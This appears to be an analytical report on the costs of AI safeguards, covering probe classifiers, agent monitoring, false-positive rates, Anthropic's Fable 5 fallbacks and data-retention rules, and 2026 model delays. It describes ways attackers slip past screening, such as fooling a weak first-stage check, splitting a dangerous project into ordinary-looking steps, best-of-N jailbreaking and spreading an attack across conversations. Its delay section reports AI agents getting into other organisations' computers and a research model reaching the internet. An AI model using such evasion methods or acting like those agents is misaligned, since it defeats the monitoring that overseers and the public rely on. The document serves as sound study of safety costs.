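The two-stage formula also supports the argument that a developer can afford expensive safety methods and stay competitive if it uses them only on the few actions that could contribute to a catastrophe. The fear that a careful developer will lose its customers usually assumes that it pays for safety on everything its models do. If only one action in a thousand were risky in this way, spending 100 times the normal cost on each of those actions would raise the total bill by only about 10 per cent (0.001 × 100 = 0.1). That money could pay for several models to review each action, or for a slower model that has passed much stricter testing. If this is right,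 methods that are far too expensive for general use are still worth developing.

The argument depends on finding the one action in a thousand with little compute or delay. This is sometimes easy. For example, a company can require extra review whenever an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) tries to move money or change an important database. Firms already let only a few employees make payments, and the permission system identifies the risky action without a classifier.

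Keeping the cost down is harder when the danger lies in what someone is asking, because false alarms then determine the cost. Anthropic's probe sends 5.5 per cent of traffic to the next check, and the great majority of that traffic must be harmless. Applying a safeguard that costs 100 times the normal amount to all of it would add 550 per cent to the total cost. To keep the increase to 10 per cent, the developer has to apply the safeguard to only 0.1 per cent of traffic, including false alarms.

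Another stage of review could clear some of the harmless requests that Anthropic's full system now refuses. The system flags 0.05 per cent of queries and adds about 1 per cent to compute. If the extra review examined only the flagged queries and used 100 times the normal compute on each, it would add another 5 per cent, for a total of about 6 per cent.

However, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned that an attacker may need to fool only the weak first check, because the stronger check runs only on requests that the first one flags. They had not tested their probes against direct attacks. Anthropic later tested the 2026 system this way, and over 1,700 hours of attacks turned up the single serious vulnerability in the table. This is good evidence that screening with little compute can work for weapons of mass destruction, where the dangerous topics are fairly distinctive.

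Google's results on cyberattack requests are more mixed. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with hacking, which often resemble legitimate requests from people defending a network. Their best probes performed about as well as a classifier built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Combining the two, with Flash deciding about 8 per cent of cases, gave a lower error rate than either alone, although the margins of error were wide. The researchers estimate that one such combination costs roughly a fiftieth as much as using Flash for everything. By the formula, a share of 8 per cent should cost about a twelfth as much, so the lower figure probably comes from a setting that sent fewer or shorter prompts to Flash.

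Standard probes trained on short prompts worked poorly on long ones, so Kramár and colleagues designed new types for long prompts. Their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to the defence. Google nonetheless added probes to its products to guard against cyberattacks.

An attacker may also divide a dangerous project into steps that each look ordinary, much as the attackers on Anthropic's older system scattered a question through computer code. No single step then ranks among the riskiest one in a thousand actions, so a check that examines actions one at a time will miss the project. The argument for concentrating safeguards is therefore strongest where permissions can separate the dangerous actions from the rest. Where a classifier has to find them, the argument holds for distinctive topics but is much weaker for hacking.

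How much compute screening adds also depends on access to the model. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), which covers monitors for open models, treats a probe as adding almost no compute only when it reuses activations from the model that wrote the text. If the probe belongs to a different model, that model must process all the text again. A company that rents a frontier model and can't see its activations needs this extra processing, while the developer doesn't.

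A separate guard model also takes up memory. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) compares probes with separate guard models on a small open model from Meta. The system needed 6.5 to 7.0 gigabytes with probes and 8.0 to 22.8 gigabytes with a guard model.

Developers may have other ways to screen accurately without a second large model. Many language models include a small module that predicts several tokens ahead to speed up text generation. In *Speculative Probing*, Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) turned this module into a classifier that added negligible overhead and matched or beat specialised models with 8 billion parameters at judging prompts in several languages.

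### Delay and the monitoring of agents

The most precise published timings come from open models. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that a linear probe added less than 0.7 milliseconds on each of six models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Processing the prompt typically took 10 to 100 milliseconds, and writing each token took 5 to 50. The probe predicted whether a model needed an outside tool, not whether a user meant harm, but a misuse probe does the same kind of calculation, and a user would not notice the delay. In a two-stage system, only requests passed to the larger classifier wait longer.

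OpenAI uses a heavier form of monitoring called Safety Reasoner, a model that works through a written policy step by step to decide whether content breaks it. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that this reasoning took as much as 16 per cent of total compute in some recent launches. This is equivalent to an overhead of up to 19 per cent on all other compute (16 ÷ 84), not far below Anthropic's 2025 figure. These are peak figures, as OpenAI often starts a launch with stricter policies and more compute for these checks, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks.

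OpenAI limits the added compute and delay by using small classifiers to choose what the Safety Reasoner examines. In some cases the check also runs asynchronously, so the user receives the answer without waiting for the result. OpenAI can still intervene afterwards, but the user may already have read the harmful part.

There appear to be no published figures for the delay, in milliseconds, that classifiers add to OpenAI's or Google's products, or separate figures for what either company spends on monitoring its agents' reasoning or actions. OpenAI uses the Safety Reasoner in ChatGPT Agent but does not break down the 16 per cent by product, and Google's study of probes covers only user inputs.

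The figures for chat can't simply replace the missing figures for agents, because an agent may take hundreds of steps on one task. If each action waits half a second for approval, 200 actions take an extra 100 seconds. An asynchronous check removes the wait, but the agent may delete a file or send a payment before the check finishes.

The computing needed to monitor an agent can also grow quickly as its task gets longer. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens to its record. A monitor that processes the record once handles 100,000 tokens. One that rereads the whole record after every step handles about 5 million, unless it stores its earlier work. Kramár and colleagues estimate that monitoring every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the cost, whereas a probe on the agent's own activations would add almost nothing. Any figure for a company's agents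 would be a guess without knowing which method the company uses and on how many steps.

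## What wrongly blocked requests cost in sales

A classifier that adds only 1 per cent to a developer's computing can still be expensive if it blocks harmless requests. The lost sales depend on how often that happens and how the affected customers respond. Developers have published a little about how often it happens and almost nothing about how customers respond.

### Why most flags can be false

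Very few people ask an AI model for help with a weapon or a cyberattack, so most of the requests that even an accurate classifier flags can be harmless. Suppose that 100 out of every million requests are harmful, and that a hypothetical classifier catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest. It would flag 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones.

- Harmful requests flagged: 100 × 0.95 = 95
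- Harmless requests flagged: 999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000
- Share of flags that are correct: 95 ÷ 5,095 ≈ 1.9 per cent

About 98 per cent of the flags are false, although the classifier handles 99.5 per cent of harmless requests correctly. In general:

share of flags that are correct = (b × t) ÷ (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate (the share of all requests that are harmful), t is the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches, and f is the share of harmless requests that it flags. When b is tiny, lowering f raises the share of flags that are correct far more than raising t does. Catching all 100 harmful requests would raise that share to only 2 per cent, while cutting f to 0.05 per cent would raise it to 16 per cent.

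The developer also chooses how cautious to be. If a stricter setting caught 99 harmful requests but flagged 2 per cent of harmless ones, the four extra catches would come with about 15,000 extra false flags. The stricter setting would be worth using if one of those four requests would have helped someone start a pandemic, but probably not if all four came from bored teenagers who would have done nothing with the answers.

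### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic made such a trade when it released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It gave a small group of vetted partners the same underlying model, under the name Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted. Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). When they flagged a request, Anthropic's next most capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead, and the user saw a notice.

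At launch, Anthropic said that under 5 per cent of sessions, on average, had any such fallback. A session is one conversation or task and may contain dozens of requests. Anthropic also warned that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and would catch some harmless requests.

Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's classifiers strict. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block so that someone who gets slightly past the boundary still hasn't reached anything dangerous. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and in biology the classifiers blocked almost everything. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while researchers refined the classifier.

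Users quickly noticed the wrongly blocked requests. The question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade the day after launch, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. ilSoftware.it reported that the immunologist Derya Unutmaz set off the safeguards with standard cancer terminology, and treated such reports as evidence against the 5 per cent figure. An average across all users can be below 5 per cent even if an immunologist meets a fallback every day, so the reports aren't evidence against it. They do show that the people who lost most had a professional reason to pay for the best model.

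*Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model, and that its fallback rate on one test, ProgramBench, was 100 per cent. Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 wherever its classifiers triggered. It also cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, as *Behold Mythos!* notes, so a buyer who relied on such a test would have seen little reason to choose it.

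A US government order of 12 June took Fable 5 off the market after a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards. Anthropic trained a stricter cybersecurity classifier that blocked their technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic said weaker models could find the same software flaws, so blocking the technique added little security. But the new classifier may have helped to get the model back on sale, which was presumably worth far more than the harmless requests it blocked.

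### The hidden restriction on AI development

Fable 5 also had a hidden restriction. Anthropic planned to reduce the quality of answers, without telling the user, when requests seemed aimed at developing frontier language models. This affected only about 0.05 per cent of traffic, but Anthropic mentioned it on page 13 of the system card, the technical report that accompanies a model, and readers found it at once. Understanding AI quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert calling it "appalling".

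The commercial damage was greater than one would expect from the small percentage. Customers who received a poor answer could no longer tell whether Fable had failed or Anthropic had held it back, even when Anthropic had not interfered with their requests. Academics who wanted to measure the model's abilities had the same problem.

Anthropic reversed the policy late on 10 June, one day after launch. It would now send these requests to Opus 4.8 and tell the user. "We made the wrong tradeoff," the company told Fortune (2026), and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

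Telling users that a request was blocked can lead to more false positives. An attacker who knows that a request has failed can reword it until a version succeeds, so the developer may need to block a wider range of requests to be equally safe. Hiding the restriction removes that feedback. It probably also lets a developer launch sooner with a cruder classifier, because customers don't complain about false positives they can't see, even though they still pay full price for a worse answer.

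Anthropic kept the restriction and gave Fortune (2026) two reasons. Its terms forbid customers to build competing AI systems with Claude, and it did not want to help foreign adversaries catch up with the United States, for example by optimising their chips. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the notice but would have preferred no restriction. Because the restriction also protects Anthropic from competitors, only part of any lost sales counts as a cost of safety.

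### Fewer flags, but in different units

Anthropic has since reported large reductions, though each figure counts something different.

| Model | Quantity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June | Sessions with any fallback | under 5% |
| Fable 5, August | Biology fallbacks across Anthropic's products | about 85% fewer |
| Fable 5.1, September | Cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code | about 60% fewer |

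For the August change, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution with detailed exemptions for harmless uses, then retrained the classifier. Most everyday questions about symptoms and lab results now reach Fable. The September figure, from Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, reflects both better classifiers and a policy change, because Fable 5.1, unlike Fable 5, is allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities.

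If cybersecurity had caused all of the original fallbacks, a 60 per cent cut would leave about 2 per cent of sessions affected, while an 85 per cent cut would leave 0.75 per cent if biology had caused them all. The current rate may lie between these figures, but it could also fall outside that range, because July's stricter classifier changed the starting rate and a session with fewer interventions may still have one and so count as affected.

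Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block", which also leaves out some lost sales. The classifiers deliberately block drug design and virology, so a chemist's blocked request for help with a new heart medicine doesn't count as a false positive, even though the request is harmless and Anthropic loses the sale. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* still advises against using Fable for professional biology research.

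There are few comparisons with other models. The same system card reports that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards trigger more readily than those of Opus 5. *Claude Opus 5*, by thezvi, reports that Opus 5's safety classifiers triggered on 5 per cent of a test called FrontierBench, down from 42 per cent, while the classifiers on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never triggered. This suggests that a customer with similar work would have had fewer interruptions with OpenAI, though one test can't establish a general difference. There appear to be no published false-positive rates for Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, and no figures from OpenAI or Google comparable to the 5 per cent of sessions.

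### Who pays for a blocked request

At first, Anthropic did not charge for requests that its classifiers blocked before Fable began answering. On 24 September 2026 it began charging for them in the categories where it finds few false positives. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists these as biology, the development of competing AI models, and attempts to make the model reproduce its internal reasoning. Blocked cybersecurity requests are still free.

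The example is a harmless biology request with 20,000 input tokens and a 1,000-token answer. Fable costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The table assumes the fallback model costs half as much, as Opus 4.8 did, and ignores discounts for stored text.

| | Blocked request | Answer | Customer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable answers | – | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Fallback, before 24 September | free | $0.125 | $0.125 |
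| Fallback, since 24 September | $0.20 | $0.125 | $0.325 |

Under the old rule, Anthropic lost half the revenue from the sale and paid for the computing it had used to check the request. The customer got a weaker answer but paid less for it. Under the new rule, the customer pays 30 per cent more for the weaker answer than Fable's would have cost. At these prices, a fallback costs the customer more whenever the input is over five times as long as the answer, which is common when people attach documents.

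Anthropic charges for some refusals because free ones let attackers test its safeguards at scale. Limiting the charge to categories with few false positives should protect most honest customers, but a toxicologist whose work Anthropic blocks on purpose now pays for each refusal. Charging also weakens one of Anthropic's incentives to fix mistakes, because a wrongly blocked biology request used to lose it money and can now bring in more than an answered one.

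If a classifier stops an answer partway through, the customer pays for the input and the unfinished text, which Anthropic advises developers to discard. Switching models can also add a charge. In a long conversation, a model stores the text it has already processed and rereads it at a discount, but a different model can't use that stored text and has to process everything again. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes a refund for this extra charge.

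### From a flag rate to revenue

A first estimate of the sales lost to fallbacks needs four inputs:

revenue lost per year = run rate × Fable's share of spending × share flagged × price difference

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, scaled up to a year, is about $68 billion. Businesses were slow to take up Fable 5, so assume that it brings in 10 per cent of this, or $6.8 billion. The price difference is 50 per cent of Fable's price. If the share flagged is 5 per cent, the loss is:

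$68 billion × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.50 = $170 million

This is 0.25 per cent of Anthropic's revenue. But the 5 per cent is a share of sessions, and the formula requires a share of revenue. Converting between sessions, requests and revenue can change the answer a hundredfold.

If each request has a one in a thousand chance of being flagged and a session contains 50 requests, 4.9 per cent of sessions will have at least one flag (1 − 0.999^50). A developer that flags 5 per cent of sessions may therefore be flagging only 0.1 per cent of requests. But the flagged sessions may be unusually valuable, because long tasks are more likely to be flagged. They contain more requests, and the classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so each extra document adds another chance of a flag.

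| Assumption | Share of Fable's revenue affected | Revenue lost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Only flagged requests go to Opus | 0.1% | $3.4m |
| Whole sessions go to Opus, and they are of average value | 5% | $170m |
| Whole sessions go to Opus, and each is worth three times as much as an unflagged one | 13.6% | about $460m |

The lowest figure is unlikely because of how Anthropic's products work. In its chat apps, a conversation that falls back to Opus stays there until the user switches back. Customers who build their own software on Claude have to set up fallback themselves, and if they haven't, Anthropic loses the full price of the answer instead of half. But other details reduce the loss. Subscribers pay the same monthly fee whichever model answers, Opus probably needs less computing power than Fable, and Anthropic now earns money on some blocked requests.

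The same arithmetic helps explain why Anthropic launched with such broad classifiers. Delaying Fable 5 by a month would have kept every session on an older model for that month. Sending 5 per cent of sessions to an older model takes twenty months to have the same effect, if those sessions are of average value and no customers leave.

### Customers who leave

Customers who leave could easily cost Anthropic more than fallbacks do. In the central estimate above, fallbacks reduce Anthropic's revenue by 0.25 per cent. Its five largest customers each provide about 5 per cent of its revenue on average, so one of them could double that loss by moving a twentieth of its spending to a rival. If false positives drove away 1 per cent of revenue, or $680 million a year, Anthropic would lose four times as much as it does from fallbacks.

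There is little evidence that wrongly blocked requests drove customers away. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes customers' requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). He is in a good position to know, but his business benefits when customers use several models, and he gave no numbers. Some dissatisfied Fable users probably moved to Opus 5, which would have let Anthropic keep part of their spending.

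Sales figures can't establish how much revenue was lost to wrongly blocked requests. The withdrawal of Fable 5 and the launches that followed make it hard to isolate the effect on summer sales. When Anthropic reduced the false positives in September, it also released a better model, cut the price of rereading stored text by 75 per cent and relaxed its rules on keeping customer data. Any total that includes customers who left therefore counts as guessed.

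An experiment on a random half of customers would be easier to justify for classifiers than for most safeguards, because Anthropic could narrow the safety margin for that half without removing the classifiers. The main risk would be weaker protection against jailbreaks during the test.

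## Keeping customer data for safety monitoring

In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring business customers to let it keep their conversations with its best models for 30 days. If a customer couldn't accept that rule, Anthropic would lose all of that customer's spending on those models. By comparison, when a classifier sends a request to a weaker model, Anthropic loses only part of the price of one answer.

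### Misuse that shows only across many requests

A check that examines one request and then discards it will miss some kinds of misuse. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. If each has a 1 per cent chance, 300 of them have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one answer (1 − 0.99^300). The check misses the prompt that succeeds, but anyone who saw all 300 together would recognise the attack.

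An attacker can also split an attack across separate conversations. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software, then later asks about remote access or what security tools can detect (Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*). Stolen passwords and access keys cause a similar problem, because a thief's requests may look ordinary unless they are compared with the customer's usual activity.

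To connect such requests, a monitoring system has to store something about the earlier ones. It could keep only a score or label for each, but an investigator would then have no text to check when the system raised an alarm. The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that developers disagree about how much raw content they need beyond those signals. Zero data retention leaves a developer with very little raw content.

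Banks, law firms and hospitals have good reasons to want zero retention. A company that lets another supplier hold sensitive data may have to notify its own customers and rewrite contracts, and some rules restrict who may read legal or medical material. Courts can also demand stored data. In 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with zero retention, because it had never stored their data.

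### The June rule and its reversal

Anthropic's rule took effect on 9 June 2026, with the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It applied to organisations with zero retention, and Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* notes that it overrode their existing agreements. Nothing changed for consumers, or for businesses whose conversations Anthropic already kept.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that customers who bought directly could turn retention on for one workspace and keep zero retention in the others. A bank could therefore use Fable on public documents without letting Anthropic retain its clients' files. By default, no Anthropic employee could read the stored conversations, but a few approved reviewers could open those that automated systems had flagged. Anthropic logged each access. It deleted unflagged conversations after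 30 days but could keep flagged ones for up to two years.

Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 on these terms, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, though there is no public count. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles, refused to run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have exposed its private questions. As a result, Fable 5 also lost a well-known independent score that might have helped sell it.

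In a risk report in mid-August, Anthropic wrote that the rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". Anthropic had a reason to emphasise its sacrifice in a safety document, and it did not quantify the risks. The rule was already two months old, so Anthropic had probably heard many of the complaints, although the passage reads as a prediction.

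OpenAI instead promised, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026), to keep offering zero retention to eligible customers. It also previewed a system called Private Safety Processing, in which automated checks would look for patterns across a customer's conversations. These would be stored on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's and encrypted with keys that only the customer held. OpenAI would receive a label for the type of activity and its severity, but not the text of the conversations.

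The next day, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic was working on something similar. Anthropic announced it on 1 September as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the 30 days of data in their own cloud storage. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with zero retention.

Work on Anthropic's new design began before OpenAI's announcement, so the announcement does not by itself explain Anthropic's retreat. Security chiefs from eight members of a banking-industry group had spent months on the design, as Help Net Security reported in *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026). Competition probably still mattered, since customers who objected to the June rule could already get zero retention from OpenAI.

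Anthropic opened its system to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November. It works for customers who buy directly or through Amazon or Google, and support for Microsoft's platform is still to come (Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026)). The 30-day rule remains the default for everyone else. OpenAI planned to start its rollout and publish a technical paper in September, but it is unclear whether it did either.

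### Fable's share of business spending

Fable 5 accounted for only about 11 per cent of business spending on Anthropic's tools more than two months after its launch, and its share had stopped growing. The figure comes from Ramp's data on 70,000 companies, reported by IBTimes Australia. This was a poor result because business users had previously tended to choose whichever model a developer billed as its most powerful.

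Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, blamed data retention for some of the trouble. Anthropic describes the retention rules in its documents as the company's decision, though IBTimes Australia attributes them to the Trump administration. Thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that Anthropic discusses Fable's retention problems on page 49 of its prospectus.

However, the 11 per cent is weak evidence about retention, because the rule changed nothing for companies that had never had zero retention. Such companies probably make up most of Ramp's panel, which leans towards fast-growing firms rather than large banks. The obvious explanation for their reluctance is Fable's high price. Miles Clements, a partner at Accel, one of Anthropic's investors, said that "most people don't need to operate at the frontier". The panel may also contain few of the customers who objected most to the rule,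 so it could miss a large loss among banks and law firms.

The June withdrawal explains the plateau less convincingly. It kept Fable off the market for less than three weeks, which would explain a bad June better than a share that had levelled off two months later. Some customers may have hesitated to rely on a model that had been withdrawn once, but IBTimes Australia reported that price and performance had come to matter more than this worry. Fable's false positives may also have discouraged biologists and security teams, whether or not they had zero retention.

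Opus 5 soon overtook Fable in the panel, but that also doesn't isolate the retention rule's effect on Fable's sales. Opus 5 was cheaper, and Anthropic had exempted it from the rule, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. Customers could have preferred it for its price or for the exemption. Those who chose Opus 5 over Fable were still Anthropic customers, so even if the rule greatly reduced Fable's sales, it could have reduced the company's revenue much less.

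A rough estimate of the loss needs four inputs:

revenue lost = annual revenue × share from zero-retention customers × Fable's share of spending × fraction of the year

Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue is about $68 billion. This estimate assumes that customers with zero retention would have spent 11 per cent of their budgets on Fable, as Ramp's panel did. Fable was on sale under the original rule for about 65 days, from 9 to 12 June and from 1 July to the end of August. Nobody outside Anthropic knows what share of its revenue comes from customers with zero retention, so the table shows results for three possible shares. The last column assumes that half of the blocked spending went to other Claude models.

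| Revenue from zero-retention customers | Fable sales blocked in 65 days | Revenue lost to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $67m | $33m |
| 20% | $266m | $133m |
| 40% | $533m | $266m |

The middle figure is about 0.8 per cent of a quarter's revenue. All three figures are guesses. They may be too high, because some of these customers turned retention on and used Fable anyway. They could also be too low, because a bank that chose OpenAI in July may have moved work that Anthropic's other models would have done, and may stay with OpenAI for years.

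Anthropic's prospectus makes a very large loss of existing customers unlikely. According to The Indian Express, customers as a group were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as they had a year earlier, including those who had since left or cut back. But this average would hardly change if a few dozen banks had held back, and it leaves out companies that never became customers.

### A comparison that would isolate retention

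The best test would be a difference-in-differences comparison of Fable sales to customers with and without zero retention, before and after 1 September, when eligible customers regained it. Total sales would also reflect the other improvements that came with Fable 5.1, including a price cut that Anthropic estimated made typical work about 25 per cent cheaper on its own. Both groups received those improvements, so comparing the groups removes much of their effect.

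Suppose Fable's share of spending rose from 2 to 9 per cent among customers with zero retention, and from 12 to 14 per cent among the others. The share rose by 7 percentage points in the first group and 2 in the second, so removing the retention rule would account for about 5 points of the first group's increase.

A difference in how much the two groups used AI agents would bias the comparison, because heavy users of agents saved up to 45 per cent from the price cut. Banks can take months to approve a new model, so a test that ended in September would miss those that began using Fable in November. The temporary offer covered only eligible customers' internal business applications, so a test should compare customers who received it with similar ones who did not.

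The same test should include total spending on Claude. If the customers who regained zero retention merely switched from Opus 5 to Fable, the rule had cost Anthropic only the difference in profit between the two models. If their total spending rose faster than other customers' did, they had been giving Claude less work because of the rule.

Ramp can't make this comparison from receipts because they don't show a customer's retention terms. Anthropic could make it, perhaps with help from the cloud companies that resell its models, but no such results appear to be public.

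### What the redesign saved and cost

Under the new system, prompts and answers go into storage that the customer controls, encrypted with the customer's own keys. Automated software scans them for patterns and creates a "Safety Case" when it finds a possible threat. As Abdullahi explains in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, the case lists the type of harm and the relevant transcripts, but doesn't include their text. The customer's security team reads the transcripts and reports back. Anthropic also gets an alert, but can't open the conversations.

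The saving is the revenue Anthropic would have kept losing under the original rule. Under the table's middle assumption, the rule would have blocked $1.5 billion of Fable sales over a full year and cost Anthropic about $750 million. The loss would probably have grown, because Anthropic intended to apply the rule to later models of similar or greater capability, and customers who refused it would have fallen further behind each year.

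Anthropic hasn't disclosed what the redesign cost. It consulted more than 100 customers and spent hundreds of hours with them, according to Mint's *Anthropic data retention policy changed*. If 100 engineers had also worked on it for six months, at $1 million each per year, they would have cost $50 million. That guess is probably too high, but it is still far below the $750 million.

Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage, which should cost very little. A million tokens of text take up about 4 megabytes, so at 2 cents per gigabyte per month, keeping them for 30 days costs less than a hundredth of a cent. Having Fable read the same tokens costs $10. Jon Turow, Anthropic's head of safeguards for its most advanced models, also expected the storage fees to be "immaterial" (Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using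 advanced AI*).

Customers will spend more on staff than on storage, because each company now has to investigate its own alerts. If an analyst spends an hour on each of 20 false alarms a week, at $100 an hour, the company pays about $100,000 a year. This expense won't appear in Anthropic's accounts, but a company that finds the work too burdensome may use Fable less.

The redesign may also make misuse harder to detect. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that human reviewers help confirm real misuse and clear false alarms. A customer's staff can do this well when a thief has stolen the company's keys, since they know what normal activity looks like and want to stop the thief. They are much less reliable when the company itself, or someone on its security team, is responsible for the misuse.

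If an attacker uses keys stolen from several companies, each company can read only its own part of the attack. Anthropic could still connect the alerts, but it couldn't read the conversations to do so. It also can't use the stored text to train better classifiers. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published detection rates for its system, so outsiders can't tell how much the added privacy reduces security.

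The temporary return to zero retention gave up more. From 1 September, eligible customers could use Fable with no stored conversations for anyone to search, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* extends this option to Fable 5.2, released in November. Real-time classifiers still check these customers' requests, but the August risk report had called retention "essential" for catching attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic went without it for these customers for at least twelve weeks.

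## Delayed, limited and cancelled releases

Holding back a whole model can reduce a developer's sales to all of its customers, who have to keep using the older model or buy from a rival, while classifiers and retention rules reduce sales to only some of them. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models and paused some of the training for new ones. Neither appears to have published an estimate of the sales it lost.

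### How a delay loses money

When a model is delayed, most customers keep paying for the older one, so the developer directly loses only the additional revenue the new model would have earned. Some customers may also switch to a rival during the delay and stay there. If the staff and chips needed for the model's successor are still assigned to the delayed model, the successor will be late too.

Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer from the earlier example, is about to release a model that would bring in $100 million a week for 26 weeks. Without the new model, its older one would bring in $60 million a week. Larkfield keeps 70 per cent of any extra revenue as profit, and it delays the release by two weeks for safety tests.

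If the date of the next model is fixed, the late model is on sale for 24 weeks instead of 26, and Larkfield never recovers the difference:

cost = weeks of delay × (new model's weekly revenue − older model's weekly revenue) × margin

2 × ($100m − $60m) × 0.70 = $56 million

This is 7.7 per cent of the extra profit the model would have earned in its six months. An outsider who counted all of the new model's sales would have estimated the cost at $140 million.

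If the whole schedule shifts, the next model also arrives two weeks late, so the late model still gets its full 26 weeks. Judged on that model alone, the delay looks almost free. Larkfield receives the same $728 million of extra profit two weeks later, which costs about $3 million at an interest rate of 10 per cent a year. But for the two weeks in which the next model should have been on sale, Larkfield is still selling its predecessor. The same thing happens at every later launch until Larkfield catches up:

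cost = weeks of delay × margin × (weekly revenue added by the first late model + weekly revenue added by each later one)

If the next three models would each have added another $40 million a week, the cost over two years is 2 × 0.70 × $160 million, or $224 million. The shifted schedule costs four times as much as the fixed one, even though no model loses any time on sale. Larkfield could avoid most of this cost by releasing the next model on its original date.

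Both results assume the new model sells equally well every week. If customers adopt it gradually, and the extra revenue climbs evenly from zero to $80 million a week over the six months, a fixed replacement date means the developer loses the two weeks with the highest revenue. The cost rises from $56 million to about $108 million.

Neither formula includes the profit lost when customers leave. If 1 per cent of Larkfield's $10 billion in annual sales went to a rival for a year, Larkfield would lose another $70 million of profit, more than the $56 million from the delay itself. A rival's launch during those two weeks could matter more than the length of the delay.

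Cancelling a model is equivalent to delaying it until its successor arrives. If Larkfield cancelled its model, it would lose the whole $728 million. This cost wouldn't include what Larkfield had spent on training, because that money is gone either way.

### The delays of 2026

Most of the delays in the table followed incidents in which AI agents got into other organisations' computers, including a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face in July. Several involved reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Pretraining is the first stage, in which the model learns from a very large amount of data.

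| Developer | What it held back | When | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public version of Mythos | April to 9 June | Danger of cyberattacks |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Securing its research systems |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Stricter safety and security requirements |
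| OpenAI | Parts of Astra's development and its release | August to early September | Astra's hacking ability |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks in summer | Claude's unauthorised access to real systems |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its frontier models | About 20 September to 1 October | A research model reached the internet |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Halted on 28 September | Unauthorised behaviour |
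| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November to January or later | A higher standard of safety |

OpenAI gave the August dates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic described its summer pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The September dates come from Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* and KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The last entry comes from WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

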